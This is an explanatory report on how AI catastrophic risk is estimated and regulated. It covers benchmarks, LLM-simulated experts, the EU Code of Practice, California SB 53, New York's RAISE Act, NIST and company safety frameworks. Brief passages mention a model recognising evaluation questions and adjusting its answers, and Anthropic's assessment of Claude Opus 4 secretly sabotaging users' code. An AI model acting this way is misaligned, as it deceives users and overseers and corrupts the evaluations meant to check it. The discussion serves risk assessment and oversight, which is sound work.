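Benchmarks are a weak basis for any of these estimates. According to Jackson and colleagues, they are most useful for showing whether an ability exists, not for estimating how often people will use it or how much harm will follow. Unlike a hacking puzzle, a company under attack may notice an intruder, disconnect its computers and call the police.

Murray and colleagues deal with this by asking experts to estimate what a model's success on puzzles implies about its usefulness in real attacks. This is better than treating a benchmark score as a measure of risk, but it moves the uncertainty from the test to the experts' judgment. The workshop's participants wanted benchmarks designed for specific scenarios, and welcomed realistic tests such as the UK AI Security Institute's simulated computer networks.

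There is also a shortage of people who understand both AI and the relevant crimes or weapons, so Murray and colleagues tried using a language model instead. They had it play five invented cybersecurity specialists, including a professional who simulates attacks on large companies, and averaged the five answers.

The simulated experts passed several tests of consistency. Their estimates of uplift rose with the difficulty of the puzzles and changed sensibly when the attackers or defenders became stronger. Estimates based on Cybench and BountyBench differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points. These results don't show that the estimates are accurate. The simulated experts' reasoning also closely matched that of one of two groups of human experts, but the human groups differed from each other, so the match is only weak evidence that the model was right.

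When one model plays five experts, their answers aren't independent. Averaging them removes some random variation, but not the errors that come from their shared training data. Irrelevant details may also affect the answers, since some models gave more money to a named victim than to anonymous ones. Jackson and colleagues add that it is circular to use language models to estimate the danger of language models. A more capable model might recognise the purpose of the questions and adjust its answers.

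Language models are still useful because analysts can ask one the same question in a hundred different ways, which would exhaust any human expert. The obvious test is to have people and models forecast next year's cybercrime figures and score both. Until somebody does this, Murray and colleagues' simulated experts are better suited to finding the estimates a specialist should review than to replacing the specialist.

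### Checking the models against events

Insurers can check a flood risk model against records of past floods, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes, and people seldom document the near misses that might substitute for one. Jackson and colleagues found that even cybercrime data is poor. Estimates of damage vary widely between sources, and databases of software vulnerabilities usually don't record whether AI played a part. As more criminals adopt AI, it will also become harder to find out how successful they would have been without it.

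Murray and colleagues argue that a numerical forecast can at least be shown to be wrong. If they predict a tenfold increase in damage and nothing changes, they will know to review their model, whereas a prediction of "significantly" more damage could fit almost any result. They are right that numbers make a failed forecast easier to spot, but the failure may still be hard to explain. If fraud losses rose to $30 million instead of the predicted $60 million, AI might have helped criminals less than the experts thought, or banks might have improved their defenses.

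Researchers can check a model more easily one part at a time. With the companies' consent, they could have some callers attempt the invented fraud with AI and others without it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in successful frauds from 0.5% to 0.8%, they would need about 11,000 calls in each group. But if they measured only whether the bookkeeper believed the caller, and AI raised that rate from 20% to 32%, they would need only about 200 calls in each group. Needing fewer calls is a good reason to divide scenarios into steps, despite the multiple-stage fallacy. Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions for such experiments before the results are known.

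Analysts can also change each estimate and see how much the total moves. If it hardly moves, an error in that estimate matters less. These checks can reveal which assumptions the model depends on most, but they can't show that it is accurate. The workshop's participants wanted analysts to record these assumptions and revisit them after events such as the release of a much more capable AI system, instead of waiting for an annual review.

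They also favored using several risk models built in different ways. Agreement between models is encouraging, though models that use the same benchmarks and experts can share the same mistakes. Models that give different totals may still support the same decision. If a payment delay halves the success rate of the hypothetical fraud, it halves the losses whether they start at $15 million or $240 million, so analysts could rank it above a weaker defense without knowing the total. Whether the delay is worth paying for does depend on the total. If it costs banks $20 million a year, it is worthwhile at the higher figure, where it saves $120 million, but not at the lower one, where it saves $7.5 million.

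## What regulators require and what AI developers publish

Unlike researchers, regulators and AI companies must decide whether a product is safe enough to release. The European Union now expects developers of the most capable models to write harm scenarios and estimate their probability, though they can give the estimate in words instead of numbers. California and New York define a catastrophe by its size and leave developers to judge its probability. The companies' own reports usually rate a model's capabilities rather than its likelihood of hurting anyone.

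### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to fulfil those duties, but companies can choose another, and following the Code isn't conclusive proof of compliance. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these duties, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

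A company that signs the Code first identifies the systemic risks of its model. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. It then writes scenarios for each risk, uses them to build a risk model, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. Signatories must therefore produce both scenarios and estimates, and test scores alone don't meet the requirement.

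The Code is much looser about the form of the scenarios and estimates. The scenarios need only be "appropriate" in number and detail. The estimate can be a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros, a single word such as "moderate", or a pair such as "unlikely" and "high". The Code's format rules would allow a company to describe a cyberattack on a hospital step by step and estimate the risk only as "moderate", even though another company might use the same word for a risk ten times as large.

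Each company also decides how much risk is acceptable and has to justify its decision. It does this mainly by defining tiers of capability, which must be measurable. Adding risk estimates to the tiers is optional. For example, "the model can guide a beginner through every step of making a known toxin" could be a tier even if nobody had estimated how many beginners would try.

The company must also leave a safety margin that allows for errors and takes into account how accurate similar assessments have been. This requirement is sensible but hard to apply when risks are estimated in words. If a company called a risk "moderate" last year and no disaster followed, nobody can work out how accurate the assessment was.

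Forecasts of capability are easier to check than forecasts of harm. For each risk with tiers, signatories must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can answer with a range of dates or a probability distribution, and within a few years it should be clear how accurate many of these forecasts were. The Code may therefore produce a better record of how well companies predict capabilities than of how well they predict harm.

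Signatories must show the regulator individual cases as well as test scores. For each relevant test, they provide at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, along with any examples that shaped their view of the risk. Random selection prevents a company from showing only its model's best behavior, but five samples will usually miss a rare failure. If 1% of a model's answers are dangerous, there is a 95% chance that none of the five will be. The regulator can ask for more samples, and would need about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer.

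### Who checks the European estimates

The company writes the scenarios, runs most of the tests and estimates the risk. Before it puts the model on the market, it sends a report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The company must explain in the report why the risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make it unacceptable. It must also compare the risk with and without safeguards, and include any available reports from outside evaluators who took part in the testing.

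Checking all this requires people who understand both the models and the threats. Before the European Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The experts who led the drafting had wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone. Outsiders can't easily make up for the shortage of staff, because EU confidentiality rules cover what companies send to the office.

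The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, test models itself, require companies to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for companies whose models pose systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies received them (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

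The requests followed several hacking incidents involving AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In September a spokesman warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A month later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described such incidents as the first test of how the EU enforces its rules. These individual cases seem to have drawn more public comment from the Commission than any estimate of risk has. It isn't yet clear whether the AI Office will accept "moderate" as an estimate or insist on something more exact.

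### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply only to those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law's text, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Serious injuries count toward the first threshold, although Jackson and colleagues describe it as more than 50 deaths.

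The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escapes the control of its developer or user

These are outlines of scenarios, and they exclude many harms. Before its repairs, the hypothetical health chatbot caused 182 serious injuries a year, more than three times the law's threshold. But the injuries happened one at a time, and the chatbot did none of these three things, so they would not count as a catastrophic risk however long they continued. A lawmaker could reasonably leave such injuries to medical regulators and the courts, but readers would not learn about them from a developer's report on catastrophic risk.

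Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and how they respond when a model reaches one. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. The law doesn't require step-by-step scenarios or probability estimates, although developers may need scenarios to assess risk well.

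An earlier draft of the law would have required outside auditors from 2030, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The final law doesn't require developers to hire an auditor, but they must describe how they use third parties and report how far outsiders were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. The office doesn't have to make its own estimate of those risks.

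Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. From 2027, the office will publish an annual report with anonymized, combined information about the incidents. The report may leave out the details that make an individual case useful to other developers, and readers can't calculate a rate from a count of incidents unless they also know how much people use each model.

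### New York's change of wording

Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that, in the first of two versions of New York's RAISE Act, harm had to be a "probable consequence" of a developer's activities. This was a test of likelihood, but it gave no number. If "probable" meant more likely than not, the test would have excluded a 10% chance of killing thousands of people, a risk almost anyone would want a developer to report.

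Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced much of it. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the new version uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California does. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

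The main difference is who oversees the companies. New York is creating an office within its Department of Financial Services that can make its own rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Financial regulators are used to asking banks for numerical estimates of rare losses, so the new office may be more comfortable requesting them than an emergency agency would be. But the act doesn't require developers to give a probability.

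### Why a severity threshold doesn't limit risk

Suppose one AI model has a 1 in 10 chance each year of causing an incident that kills 60 people, and another has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing the same incident. Both scenarios exceed the threshold of 50 people, but the first model's expected harm is six deaths a year and the second's is six deaths per million years. The threshold classifies both outcomes as catastrophes but doesn't account for their probability, so it can't show which model is safe enough to release.

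The words "foreseeable and material" exclude some risks. A lawyer might well argue that a 1 in 10 million chance isn't material. But one developer could set the threshold for materiality at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 100,000, and neither would clearly be breaking the law.

A limit on risk needs to specify a probability, a period and a denominator as well as a severity. An example is "no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a model seriously injures or kills more than 50 people in one incident." This limit could apply to each model or to all models combined. If a hundred models each just meet it and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one such incident is about 1% a year. To keep the combined chance at 1 in 10,000, each model's risk would have to be about 1 in a million.

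A single threshold also treats every disaster above it alike. An incident that kills 51 people and one that kills five million are both catastrophic under the California law. Farmer's proposal for nuclear reactors, which set lower probability limits for larger accidents, would avoid this. A regulator could, for example, allow a 1 in 10,000 chance of more than 50 deaths but only a 1 in 100 million chance of more than 50,000.

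The legislature wrote that SB 53's aim was more transparency, and the law's threshold determines which dangers developers must assess and disclose. The law was never meant to limit risk, so people who read the disclosures have to judge for themselves whether the risk is acceptable. To do that, they need to know how likely the harm is.

### The NIST framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 for voluntary use by any organisation. The framework defines risk by the probability of an event and the size of its consequences, and it recommends documenting the likelihood and magnitude of each impact. Organisations can describe risks in numbers, words or both, and they set their own risk tolerance.

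According to Ziosi and colleagues, the framework asks organisations to specify why they are building a system, who has a stake in it and what is important about the setting where people will use it. This helps them write scenarios, because a hospital that described its patients would be more likely to think of the woman on a blood thinner than one that described only its software. But listing intended uses is not enough for general-purpose models, because criminals and careless users will find others.

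| | Scenario | Probability | Who sets the acceptable risk | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Required for each systemic risk | Required, but can be in words | The company, with reasons | The AI Office and some outside evaluators |
| California | Three outlines in the definition | Not required | The company | State officials receive summaries and incident reports |
| New York, from 2027 | Same as California | Not required | The company | A new state office that can make rules |
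| NIST | Description of uses and setting | Recommended, can be in words | The organisation | Nobody, unless the organisation arranges it |

### One scenario at three companies

Sixteen AI developers signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and several have published frameworks for managing severe risks. Most of these frameworks use capability thresholds. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company must add safeguards, improve its security or delay the release. Jackson and colleagues point out that the thresholds tend to depend on phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which are too vague to enforce consistently.

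In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each took precautions against much the same scenario, in which someone without expert skills uses a chatbot to make a biological weapon. All three have since released far more capable models, so their 2025 decisions are useful for comparing how they reasoned, but not for judging today's risk.

In a small trial, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some could use Claude Opus 4, and others had only the internet. Plans written with the model scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those written without it. Anthropic released the model in May 2025 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model was capable enough to need them.

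OpenAI reached a similar position two months later with ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The company had no definitive evidence that the agent could give a novice enough help to cause severe biological harm, but as a precaution it rated the agent "High" for biological and chemical capability, which triggered extra safeguards.

Google DeepMind's framework includes early warning levels, which a model should reach before it becomes dangerous enough to cross the main threshold. In August 2025 the company announced that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the early warning level for help with weapons of mass destruction. This meant the model needed closer testing, not that it had crossed the main threshold.

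Anthropic also wrote a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 might secretly sabotage its users' work. In one scenario, the model would hide faults in computer code. Anthropic weighed this against tests of the model's behavior, the model's limited ability to plan in secret, and the company's own monitoring. It concluded that the risk of sabotage leading to a catastrophe was "very low, but not completely negligible".

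| Company and model | Threat scenario | Evidence | Conclusion | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | A person with basic training makes a biological weapon | Planning trial with and without the model | Dangerous capability can't be ruled out | Words |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | A novice makes a known biological or chemical weapon | Tests of biological knowledge and laboratory problem-solving | "High" capability, as a precaution | Band |
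| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | An attacker with limited resources gets help with a weapon | Tests of relevant technical knowledge | Early warning level reached | Band |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | The model secretly sabotages its users' work | Behavior tests and monitoring | "Very low" risk | Words |

None of these conclusions is a probability of harm. The two bands describe what a model can do before the company adds safeguards, so they aren't bands of risk either. OpenAI's "High" means only that the model might be able to help with an attack, though a reader might think it means that an attack is likely.

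A score of 63% in Anthropic's trial rates a plan, not the probability of an attack. Because the trial ended with a written plan, it provides no evidence about how often a good plan fails in the laboratory, and little evidence about how many people would try to make a weapon or get past the safeguards.

"We can't rule it out" is a reasonable basis for adding safeguards that are a small burden compared with the possible harm. It is less useful for harder decisions, such as whether to cancel a product. Nobody can rule out harm from any capable model, so a company making that decision would need to know how large the remaining risk was. "Very low" describes likelihood, but one reader could take it to mean 1 in 100 and another one in a million, just as the Joint Chiefs and Kennedy understood "a fair chance" differently.

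The companies and governments also set different thresholds for harm. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's threshold is far lower, so an incident that injured 200 people would be catastrophic under that state's law but not severe under OpenAI's framework.

In each of these cases the company wrote the scenarios, chose the tests and decided what the results meant. Outside specialists tested some of the models before release. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report and agreed that the risk was very low but disagreed with parts of the argument. This was a more serious check than most reports receive, but Anthropic had invited it, and a company that expected harsher comments could choose not to request a review.

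### The case for mandatory numbers

Legislators could require developers to give a probability, or a range, for each catastrophic scenario. Jackson and colleagues argue that numerical risk models would let regulators compare AI risks with those in other fields, set enforceable thresholds and decide which dangers to examine first.

Regulators can't easily compare risks that are described only in words. Suppose five companies each report a "low" risk of causing a catastrophe in the coming year. Assuming the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 1 in 2,000 if each company means 1 in 10,000, but nearly 1 in 10 if each means 1 in 50. A government would receive the same five reports in both cases, even though it should respond very differently.

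Numbers would also make companies more accountable. If a developer calls a risk low and an accident follows, it can insist that low never meant zero. A developer that had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance could say the same, but the accident would be strong evidence that its estimate was wrong, and investigators could look for the step that caused the error. A developer using words might call the risk "low" for two successive models, but if it published estimates that rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500, it would have to explain why it was still releasing the second model.

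Regulators could rarely test a catastrophe estimate directly, but they could check the smaller forecasts it depends on, such as how many people will get past a safeguard or how much the next model will help a novice. If a company got these badly wrong, regulators would have less reason to trust its catastrophe estimate.

### The case against

The most common objection to numerical risk estimates is that they look more certain than they are. Reviewers of the Reactor Safety Study, for example, praised its methods but criticised how it presented its uncertainty. Companies could report ranges instead of single figures. A range from 1 in 20 to 1 in 100,000 would be embarrassing to publish, but regulators would learn from it that nobody knows how large the risk is, which they can't learn from a rating of "low". Politicians and journalists may still quote only the end of the range that suits them.

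Weak data is a harder problem. The AI Act's Code requires state-of-the-art risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues report that experts don't agree on what the state of the art is. Participants in their workshop also worried that developers report successes more readily than failures, and that there is no standard template to make test results comparable across companies. Verbal ratings such as "low" depend on the same poor data, as defenders of numbers can point out, but that doesn't show that a number would improve anyone's decision.

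Companies might also manipulate their risk estimates. Suppose a regulator forbids any model with more than a 1 in 15,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. A developer divides its scenario into four steps, gives each a 10% chance and gets 1 in 10,000, which is over the limit. It then adds a fifth step that an attacker would complete half the time, and the estimate falls to 1 in 20,000. The fifth step might be a real obstacle, or the developer might have already accounted for it in the first four. An outside reviewer would need to know a great deal about the attack to tell which is true.

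Verbal risk ratings are even easier to game than numerical ones, since a company can call almost any risk "moderate". But a numerical limit gives companies an exact target, and a lot of money may depend on meeting it. This is a good reason for independent specialists to make their own estimates, and for regulators to specify the scenarios so that companies can't choose only convenient ones. It may also be a reason to collect estimates for a few years before using them to approve or ban models.

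Liability may also discourage honest numbers. California prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a lawyer may think "low" is safer to publish than "between 0.1% and 2%" because it is harder to prove false. The law protects statements that are reasonable and made in good faith, which should cover an honest estimate that turns out to be wrong, but companies might still prefer not to test this in court. If every developer had to give a number, none would put itself at a disadvantage by being more specific than its competitors.

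Another approach is to prohibit certain capabilities without estimating how often people would misuse them. Jackson and colleagues compare this with the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons, which treat some risks as intolerable. Regulators could then avoid many of the hardest estimates, such as how many terrorists there are, but they would still have to decide how much evidence they need that a model lacks the capability. By the rule of three, a model that fails all 30 attempts to design a weapon could still have a true success rate of up to about 10%. If it fails all 3,000 attempts, the limit falls to about 0.1%. Regulators would still have to choose a numerical limit.
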